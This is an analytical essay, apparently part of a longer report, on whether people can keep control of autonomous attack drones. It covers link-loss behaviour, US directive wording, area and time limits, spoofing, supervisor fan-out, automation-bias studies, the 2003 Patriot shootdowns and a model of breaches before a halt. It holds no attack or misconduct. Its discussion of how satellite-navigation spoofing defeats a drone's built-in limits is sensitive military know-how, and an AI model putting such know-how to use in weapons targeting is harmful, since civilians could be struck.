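Designers have to decide before launch how a weapon will respond if it loses its link to its operators. The most cautious response is to return to base, which hands the decision back to people. This requires enough battery, a way to navigate if satellite signals are also jammed, and a crew willing to receive an armed drone they cannot communicate with.

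The drone can also loiter until the link returns. This works against brief interference, but near a permanent jammer the drone will probably run out of battery first. Or it can abort by disarming the warhead and coming down on open ground. Disarming matters because a warhead that misses its target can still kill, as the deaths beside the apartment building show.

A fourth response is to continue to a target that a person has already selected. The weapon remains semi-autonomous and a person still made the decision to attack, but nobody can withdraw that decision. If a family walks up to the selected truck ten seconds after the link fails, the drone will hit the truck unless its software can detect people and abort.

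Finally, the weapon can search for a new target. Once it does, it is an autonomous weapon, even if it was not one at launch. The same airframe can support all five responses, so the choice between them may be just a setting. A unit under constant jamming has an incentive to choose one of the last two, because the other three let the enemy defeat an attack by switching on a jammer.

In the 40-drone case, losing the link does not necessarily interrupt the attacks. The drones keep applying their three limits, but the unit members who were watching can no longer stop an attack.

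### The link-loss clause in the American directive

The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued by the US Department of Defense in 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they do not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. Such a weapon could still return, loiter, abort or continue to its selected target. The clause did not cover autonomous weapons like the 40 drones. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, quotes the clause without its words about communications, which makes the clause look like a general rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

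The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive omits the clause that barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact. It now exempts these weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons. A drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so three senior officials would have to approve it. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard categories, so the practical change is smaller than it appears. But engineers no longer have an explicit test to pass in which someone cuts the link and checks that the weapon selects no new targets.

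The directive's general rule on time and area only partly covers the loss of a link. A jammed weapon cannot receive more input from an operator, so the rule requires it to stop once it can no longer finish an engagement within the intended constraints. But if the link fails while the drone is still inside its square and within its time limit, the rule does not require it to stop.

The 2023 glossary also defines "failure" to include degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. Designers must reduce the resulting risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but it need not be as low as it would be if the weapon never attacked. The glossary also says an "operator-supervised" weapon must let operators end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the system fails. Together, these definitions make it hard to describe a weapon as operator-supervised if the only way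 to stop it is a radio link that the enemy can jam, though the directive does not state this conclusion.

### Limits on area and time

An area limit is the easiest built-in limit to check. The software compares the target's position with the boundaries of the permitted area, which requires no judgement about what the target is.

The older the information about a target, the larger the area a weapon has to search. CNAS describes a 1980s American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which searched the whole area the target ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour. After an hour, that circle has four times the area and may contain many other ships. The navy never used the missile in combat.

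A later American weapon, LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. The square in the 40-drone case is smaller, at about 39 square miles, but the drones stay over it indefinitely.

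An enemy can defeat an area limit by spoofing, which means transmitting counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. Once the drone's receiver follows these signals, the enemy can shift the position the drone computes, and every limit based on position shifts by the same amount. If the error is 3 km along one side of the square, 30 per cent of the ground the drone treats as permitted lies outside the real square.

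A much smaller error can defeat the 200 m buffer around a hospital. If the drone's computed position is 300 m off, it may locate a vehicle at the hospital's door as being 300 m away from the hospital, and the buffer no longer prevents an attack. The same error moves the square by only 3 per cent of its width, so the area limit would still seem to be working. The drone's log would also contain the false position. The enemy may cause such a strike without wanting the hospital hit, because a defender who spoofs a drone to save a headquarters may not know or control where it will strike instead.

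Designers can make spoofing harder by adding motion sensors or cameras that match the ground to stored images, and by forbidding attacks when the positioning methods disagree. The V2U apparently uses a camera this way. However, smoke, snow and bomb damage can make the ground look different from the stored images.

A time limit is harder to defeat than an area limit. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a few seconds a day at most, and no enemy can jam it from outside as long as the drone does not reset it from satellite signals. The timer also backs up the area limit, because a drone that flies at 100 km/h and disarms itself after 12 minutes cannot strike more than 20 km from its launch point, even if spoofed signals have given it a completely wrong position.

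Camilla Cooper, a Norwegian specialist in military law, recommends time limits for targets whose legal status may change. Her example in the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) is a bridge that becomes a lawful target because enemy forces are expected to cross it at a certain time. A timer can end permission to attack the bridge once that time has passed. But if the forces take another road an hour early, the permission remains in place until the timer runs out.

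### Limits on the type and number of targets

A limit on target type depends on how well the weapon can recognise targets. The trade publication Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for the V2U to detect armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else on a battlefield looks like them. But both armies in Ukraine also drive to the front in ordinary civilian vehicles, which would be very difficult for a drone to identify as military unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in. Software can therefore apply a limit to armour fairly well, but much of the enemy's transport will get through. If a commander widens the target profile to include that transport, civilians' vehicles will match it too.

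"Do not attack civilians" is harder still, because civilians have no common shape or heat signature. Cooper would use an easier test, programming the weapon to cancel an attack if any unidentified people appear within the warhead's effects radius, and to attack only when expected harm to civilians is zero or very low. The software would then not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which she regards as a commander's decision. This is a sensible use of what machines can do, but a camera cannot see people in a cellar or behind a wall.

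Target-type limits work best where there is hardly anything else to hit. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Zaporizhzhia has none of these advantages. Tom's Hardware reports that its defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheeting can make software miss a propane tank it was trained to find, the software may also mistake other odd shapes for one.

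A limit on target types can also direct a weapon at civilian targets. According to Rzeczpospolita, Ukrainian experts concluded from the recovered code that the developers had trained the system to attack propane tanks, among other objects. If so, the code restricted the drone to certain types of target, including civilian ones.

A limit on the number of attacks is easy to enforce on a single drone but harder to enforce on a group. A drone that destroys itself in its attack can attack only once. But if a commander allows 40 drones a total of ten attacks, the drones would have to share a record of every attack to apply that cap in flight, and jamming can cut those links as well. The unit could instead arm only ten drones, or give only ten of them permission to attack. Some of those ten would never find a target, but the group could not exceed the cap. The unit also has to carry the count over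 to replacement drones, or each one will add another permitted attack. The cap doesn't restrict what the drones hit, so ten strikes on buses would comply with it.

### What happens when the link comes back

A well-designed weapon narrows what it may do when it loses its link or its position fix. It then needs a rule for when it may attack again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a careless rule gives the enemy a way to influence the weapon. If a single good reading restores full permission, an enemy can choose when the weapon is free to attack by briefly pausing the jamming. An enemy who can also spoof can jam the real satellite signals and supply one clean but false position inside the permitted square, restoring the weapon's permission while it is somewhere else.

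Oktenli's principle is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". One failed condition should remove the permission at once. Restoring it should require sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent sensor, a new order from the operator, or some combination. A thermostat uses the same idea, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it does not switch rapidly on and off. If the target track or the software changes before the attack, the restored permission should lapse. Oktenli also wants testers to jam and spoof the weapon and plot its permissions throughout. Pentagon procedures do not yet explicitly require this as a standard measurement.

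An enemy can exploit slow recovery. If a drone needs 30 seconds of clean signal before it may attack, a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds can block its attacks indefinitely. The jammer would transmit for only about 3 per cent of the time, so it would be harder to locate than one that runs continuously. Critics could object that this lets the enemy protect itself with little effort. Oktenli answers that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that a weapon without permission to attack can still navigate, follow a target, relay data or move to a holding area.

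He would also let the weapon still attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agree. That would make it more useful under jamming, but restraint against those targets would again depend on the weapon's ability to recognize them. He argues from engineering and does not describe an incident in which an enemy exploited such a recovery rule.

### What mine law requires of weapons out of control

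States have already agreed rules for weapons that their users can no longer control. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines, and some drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral vessels, even after the war. In response, the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines set limits that had to be built into the weapon. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

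The first of these is in effect a link-loss rule, since it requires the weapon to disarm itself without any further order once human control ends. A comparable rule for drones would need a limit of minutes rather than one hour. A mine in a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles in an hour, whereas a drone at 100 km/h crosses the 10 km square in six minutes.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both mechanisms together, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and self-destruction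 only just meets its standard, the back-up can fail no more than once in a hundred cases.

Engineers can test a batch of mines against these numbers because whether a mine has stopped working does not depend on whether it is in a desert or a town. A standard of one wrong target in a thousand would be much harder to test, since the result would depend on how many tractors and buses were in the trial.

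The back-up requirement is worth copying for drones. A drained battery brings a drone down but may leave its explosive charge live. Meduza reports that some of the AI-equipped Molniyas failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. So a self-deactivating drone has to make its fuse safe as well as stop flying.

The history of mine law also suggests that self-destruct mechanisms offer limited protection. A mine set to destroy itself after 30 days can still maim a child before then. Most states later joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves. The United States did not join because it wanted to keep self-destructing mines. Unlike drones, mines stay where they are put, so armies can fence, mark or map a minefield. Mine law is also only an analogy, because the treaties do not cover drones and both versions of the American directive exclude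 mines.

### When circumstances change after launch

The main objection to built-in limits is that their designers have to anticipate everything that might matter. An hour after launch, for example, the two sides may agree to let ambulances into the square. A supervisor with a working link might pass this on to the drone, but a drone without a link continues to apply the limits it took off with. Adding a data link to LOCAAS was a possible remedy, but CNAS notes that it would have raised the cost and introduced new vulnerabilities.

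A short flight reduces the problem by limiting how old the information behind an attack can be. Suppose that, once every ten hours on average, something happens in the square that would make the commander withdraw his permission. If such events are random, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent during a 30-minute flight and about 39 per cent during a five-hour flight. These figures are illustrative, but they help explain why Pentagon leaders worried about longer missions. The benefit disappears if the unit loads the same settings into every replacement, because each launch restarts the timer without updating the commander's decision. If he revises his limits only when he reads the daily report, a drone on a 30-minute flight may be acting on a decision that is a day old.

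Defenders of these weapons can reply that commanders have always used some weapons they could not recall, such as artillery shells. The law judges the decision to fire a shell by what was known at the time. But a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two and lands near a point somebody chose. An autonomous drone may search for hours and strike something nobody had seen when it took off.

Cooper accepts that more complex tasks and surroundings make outcomes harder to predict, so she would narrow the scope of autonomous attacks. With her restrictions, the objection has little force against a weapon that searches for tanks for ten minutes over an empty battlefield, but it is much harder to answer for a drone that circles a town for an afternoon. A ceasefire is a problem for both because it immediately ends permission to attack any target, and a weapon that cannot receive the order may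 keep attacking until its timer or battery runs out.

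## Can a distant supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

Even with a working link, a supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if he is looking at the right drone, recognises the mistake and acts before impact. One person can do this for one drone at least some of the time, but armies want autonomous weapons partly so that one person can oversee many.

### How many drones can one person watch?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one operator can handle fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the idea in the early 2000s, and its usual formula is:

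fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand what the robot is doing and correct it. If each robot has a neglect time of five minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the operator can attend to ten other robots before the first needs attention again. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is then 10 + 1 = 11.

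This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that robots never need help at the same moment. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, later worked with colleagues on a version that gives a lower result because it includes the time robots spend waiting for the operator.

Suppose one person watches the 40 drones and needs 30 seconds to check each drone's video, its position and whatever its software is tracking. A full round takes 20 minutes, so each drone goes unchecked for 19.5 minutes at a time. One person is enough only if every drone is safe to leave alone for that long. A drone that is only circling may be, but one that has chosen a target might finish its dive in ten seconds.

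At any moment, the supervisor has a one in 40 chance of watching a particular drone. With 48 attacks a day, he would see the start of about one a day. If one attack in twenty is wrong, he would see the start of a wrong one about once in 17 days, and he would have ten seconds for a check that takes 30.

Neglect time therefore depends on what the supervisor is trying to prevent. It may be many minutes if he is keeping the drones from colliding or running out of battery, but it is shorter than the time between target selection and impact if he is trying to prevent a wrong attack. Fan-out then falls to about one drone per supervisor, so the unit would need 40 people watching at once, or 120 to cover a day in three eight-hour shifts.

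A better design would have each drone alert the supervisor when it picks a target. The 40 drones together attack only twice an hour, so if each alert takes him 30 seconds to check, he would be busy for one minute an hour. The time he has to stop a wrong attack then depends mostly on what the drone does while he checks. If it dives unless he objects, he still has only ten seconds, minus the delay in the video and in sending his command. If it circles until he approves, he has as long as the target stays put and the battery lasts.

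### One commander and a hundred robots

In a programme called OFFSET, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how many robots one person can command. The final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

On the main days of data collection, their team deployed 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a nearby building and could not see the swarm directly. He loaded a mission plan and ordered "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could choose which vehicles to send. The robots looked for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies and explosives, and "neutralised" enemies by Bluetooth.

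The researchers measured the commander's workload with a speech microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded his heart rate, breathing and posture. From these, software estimated his mental, physical, speech and auditory load, then combined the estimates with an assumed visual load into an overall score out of 100. Of 12,181 usable scores, 3.2 per cent were 60 or higher, which counted as overload. The software produced a score every five seconds, so this amounts to roughly half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

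The weakest part of the measure is visual load, which probably matters most to someone working through a headset. The eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average value from a model of a different task. That part of the score would therefore not rise when a commander had far too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and the team had no speech data for some shifts. There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system.

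The commanders also had a lot of help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and managed the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team split the work into five roles, including a swarm commander who set objectives and a separate operator who controlled the robots.

Adams told Oregon State University, where she works, that one person can't drive that many vehicles individually. She compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. In the formula's terms, the team reached a fan-out of about 100 by building robots that needed little attention.

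The evaluation is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm without constant overload, but much weaker evidence that one person can restrain it. It measured workload, not whether a commander noticed that a robot was about to engage the wrong target. A commander who tells 40 drones to search a square may have a light workload and still not notice that one of them is about to attack a bus.

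### Why people accept a machine's mistake

Even if an alert directs the supervisor to the right drone, he sees a target that software has already labelled as a military vehicle. He may then show automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. He might approve a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier, or overlook a clinic beside the target because the software did not flag it.

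Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong.

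Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about the technology are overconfident in it, and that those who learn more come to understand its limits. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice also followed the AI less often than those who had identified none.

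Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, which gave many of them good reason to listen to the advice. They were also ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

To make the stakes feel real, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were directing drone strikes and reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided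 whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, most participants gave way:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, and participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

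Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification. The participants weren't trained personnel, and they never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. They also could not check the advice, because the symbol that would have shown the right answer was gone.

### Do military trainees defer less?

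Newer results from military trainees are more encouraging. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of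 rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career, did better in practice, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. Cadets are also not experienced weapon operators, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss something the machine did not flag.

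The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, each with a four in nine chance of AI advice, so the whole group should have had about 524 such rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the comparison.

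For a restraint limit, it matters which advice people reject, because ignoring a correct warning that a vehicle is a bus may lead to its passengers' deaths, while ignoring a correct message that it is military only leaves the enemy with a truck.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, also suggests that people do not always defer blindly to machines. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those who had a robot adviser described following it blindly, though people do not always know or admit what swayed them. One participant considered the machine useful for intelligence but distrusted its advice. A supervisor with that attitude could still strike a bus if the machine's intelligence wrongly identified it as a military target.

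The cadets' results differ from those of Holbrook's participants partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. But the tasks also differed. The cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a doubtful memory. A distant supervisor is closer to the cadets' position if he has sharp video of a bus, and closer to that of Holbrook's participants if he has a blurred image and a label that reads "military vehicle, 91 per cent".

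### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar and software to detect, classify and track incoming objects. It can fire automatically or on an operator's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The crews were close to their weapons but worked from screens and could not see the aircraft, so their view was much like that of a supervisor hundreds of kilometres away.

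On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software had classified the Tornado this way because of how it was flying. The system received no reply to the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

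A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which limited the crew's picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

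On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The software had falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says the crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", the system, still in automatic mode, fired by itself. If that account is right, nobody decided to attack the aircraft. The crew could have held fire by keeping the launchers on standby, but they did not realise that the system would fire once the launchers were ready.

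Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Relying on automation made sense against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator oversight and control, and criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units.

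With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error was likely to happen. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if the Patriots fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, two of their eleven engagements were mistakes. An operator who knew both rates would have had good reason to doubt that an unexpected target was hostile, even though the system was nearly always right about the aircraft it tracked.

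John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, studied the human side of the accidents and revisited the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He concluded that automation had changed operators from active controllers into supervisors, but that the army had not changed its training or staffing to match. Crews drilled routine procedures, but they needed the expertise to judge whether the software was wrong. He attributed their trust in the software to how the army had designed the job, and he doubted that people can monitor a reliable machine for long periods and then step in skilfully at short notice.

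Other air defence systems have similar problems. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reviewed the two Patriot accidents and the shootdowns of three airliners. Operators often have little to do and then suddenly too much, struggle to understand complex software, and may have only a couple of seconds to decide.

Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Training supervisors simply to distrust their software would therefore be a mistake.

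The Patriot evidence is most relevant to what a supervisor can tell from a screen. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, who feared for their own lives, a drone supervisor 300 km away can let a target go without endangering himself. But the crew had about a minute and no long-distance link to slow them down, so they had more time than the supervisor gets if a drone starts its dive before he has seen the target.

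### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

In Ukraine, software called Avengers searches drone and camera video for enemy equipment. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The software does not fire weapons. People confirm the targets and decide what to attack, and Ukrainian officials say the software's role is to filter information for human judgement. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they no longer have time to examine.

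Spread evenly, 12,000 detections a week is one every 50 seconds. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 100 hours, which three analysts working 40 hours a week could manage. A proper review might take ten minutes if the analyst has to compare older images or ask a nearby unit what is there. The total would then be 2,000 hours, enough to occupy 50 analysts. The volume therefore becomes a problem only if careful review takes much longer than 30 seconds, or if many targets arrive at once.

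The article does not report how long Ukrainian analysts spend on each target, how many they reject or how many of the 12,000 lead to an attack. It identifies a plausible risk but does not show that review in Ukraine has already become a formality. It also says that review has become a formality in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think one well-known part of that claim is probably wrong, the early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess targets from a system called Lavender. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

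Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the AI-based Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were probably moving information around rather than questioning targets, so scrutiny may have fallen far less than staffing. But an army that cuts staff because software finds targets faster has fewer people to notice when the software is wrong.

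For some kinds of defence, Ukraine may not want a person to review each interception. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as able to destroy incoming drones without such approval, and argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor fire under rules set beforehand. In the defence ministry's account of its newer interceptors, however, an operator selects the target.

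### Slower attacks, smaller groups and approval before firing

Supporters of human control can reply that most of these failures come from how armies have organised the work. A supervisor can still prevent many wrong attacks if the force slows its attacks, gives each supervisor fewer weapons to oversee, trains supervisors to question the software and requires approval before each strike.

Giving each supervisor fewer weapons helps, but on its own it requires many more staff for a limited gain. With four drones per supervisor, a round of checks takes two minutes instead of 20, but each drone is still unwatched three-quarters of the time. The unit would need ten supervisors on each shift, and most dives would still begin unobserved.

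Requiring approval before each attack is much more effective, because if the supervisor misses an alert, no attack happens. It also lets one person cover more drones, as long as the drones rarely find targets at the same time. But the supervisor can still approve a wrong attack. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, he receives 2.4 wrong ones a day. If he accepts 8 per cent of them, roughly the cadets' rate with wrong advice, one wrong attack gets through about every five days. If he defers as often as Holbrook's participants did, about three get through every two days. Neither experiment can predict what happens in war, but the same approval rule could stop most wrong attacks or fewer than half of them, depending on how well the supervisor can judge the proposals.

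The cadets' results and Hawley's work give some support for training, though neither proves that a particular course would have prevented a particular accident. Supervisors would need to practise on cases in which the software is wrong but reports high confidence. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of experiments, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As the drones' software improves, their supervisor will see fewer errors and may become worse at catching the ones that remain.

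Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. This is sensible, but participants in their study had already committed to an answer before getting the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot's answer was different. Independent evidence would probably help more. The drone could send a second view from another angle, or the supervisor could have a current map of bus routes and clinics.

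An army could also test whether supervisors reject wrong targets by planting some among the software's proposals. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. If a supervisor approves nine of ten planted images of civilian buses, the commander learns before anyone is killed that the safeguard has failed. The planted images would have to resemble the software's actual errors, or supervisors would learn to spot the tests but not the errors.

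A slower tempo gives all these measures time to work. The Cipher Brief recommends reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and allowing supervised autonomy for urgent defence. The 40 drones hunt vehicles on the ground, so they can usually wait for a 30-second check, though some trucks will drive under trees and escape during it. Requiring approval also stops the attacks whenever the supervisor loses the link, so a unit under heavy jamming may switch the requirement off.

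## How much harm can occur before a report leads to a halt?

Even if nobody stops a faulty drone in flight, the commander can prevent later attacks once he learns of the fault. But with periodic reporting, the drones keep breaking a limit until a report reveals the violation, somebody acts on the report, and the order to halt reaches the unit.

### Damage before people regain control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term damage potential for the damage a failing weapon can do before people correct it. Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, and the time people need to notice the failure and respond. It does not depend on how often the weapon fails, so a weapon that rarely fails may still be riskier to use than one that fails more often.

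Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, supposing that all four have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its only attack. The other two weapons are versions of a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and can search for 8 to 24 hours. If the drone needs approval for each shot, its operator can stop it after the first mistake, but otherwise it can keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

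People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and did not prevent them. Scharre argues only that they then regained control before the losses multiplied. The conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. A day later, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was killed. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could observe or halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. That is a counterfactual, but the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* also gives the risk of "high-tempo fratricide" as a reason for armies to keep people in the chain of decisions.

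### One fault in forty drones

Identical weapons share software flaws, so Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. In 2007, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a shared software flaw caused eight F-22 fighter aircraft to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The line's location was known, but Scharre notes that testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

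Suppose each of the 40 drones has a one in ten chance of carrying a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about four drones will have one, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero. If the drones share one piece of software, there is a one in ten chance that all 40 have the fault and a nine in ten chance that none do. The average is four faulty drones in both cases, but only shared software creates a real chance that the whole fleet is faulty at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that the same is true of fleets of software agents, where adding more agents does not average out the harm from a bad update.

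Scharre contrasts this with human error, which he calls idiosyncratic because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. But this is a difference of degree. The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the same software, so different crews were prone to the same error. Identical drones also encounter different conditions, so a fault that appears only when a tractor is covered in snow will affect only the drones that encounter such a tractor.

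### A model of delayed reports

A simple model can estimate how many breaches a shared fault causes before a report leads to a halt. It has four inputs:

- v, the number of breaches per hour
- d, the detection probability, or the chance that a breach appears in a report and somebody recognises it
- T, the number of hours between reports
- D, the number of hours from a report that reveals a breach to the halt

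The expected number of breaches before the halt is:

v × [T / (1 − e^(−vdT)) + D]

On average, one report reveals vdT breaches. If breaches occur at random times, the chance that a report reveals none is e^(−vdT), so the chance that it reveals at least one is 1 − e^(−vdT). If that chance were one in four, the commander would need four reports on average to learn of the fault. Dividing T by the chance that a report reveals a breach therefore gives the expected number of hours until one does. Adding D gives the expected hours until the halt, and multiplying that total by v gives the expected number of breaches before the halt.

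Under the model's assumptions, the fault begins just after a report and causes breaches at a steady average rate. Each breach has the same chance of detection, regardless of whether the others are detected. One recognised breach is enough for the commander to order a halt, and the halt stops every attack. He never halts the drones by mistake.

In the 40-drone case, the drones make two attacks an hour. If one attack in ten is a breach, v is 0.2 breaches an hour. These inputs are illustrative.

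| Expected breaches before the halt | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reports, halt 12 hours later | 7.7 | 15.0 |
| Hourly reports, halt 1 hour later | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Instant reports, instant halt | 2.0 | 10.0 |

With daily reports and a detection probability of 0.5, any one report has a 91 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Most of the 7.7 breaches happen while people wait, with 4.8 in the first 24 hours and 2.4 in the 12 hours before the halt. Hourly reports, with a halt one hour later, remove most of that waiting and cut the total by 70 per cent.

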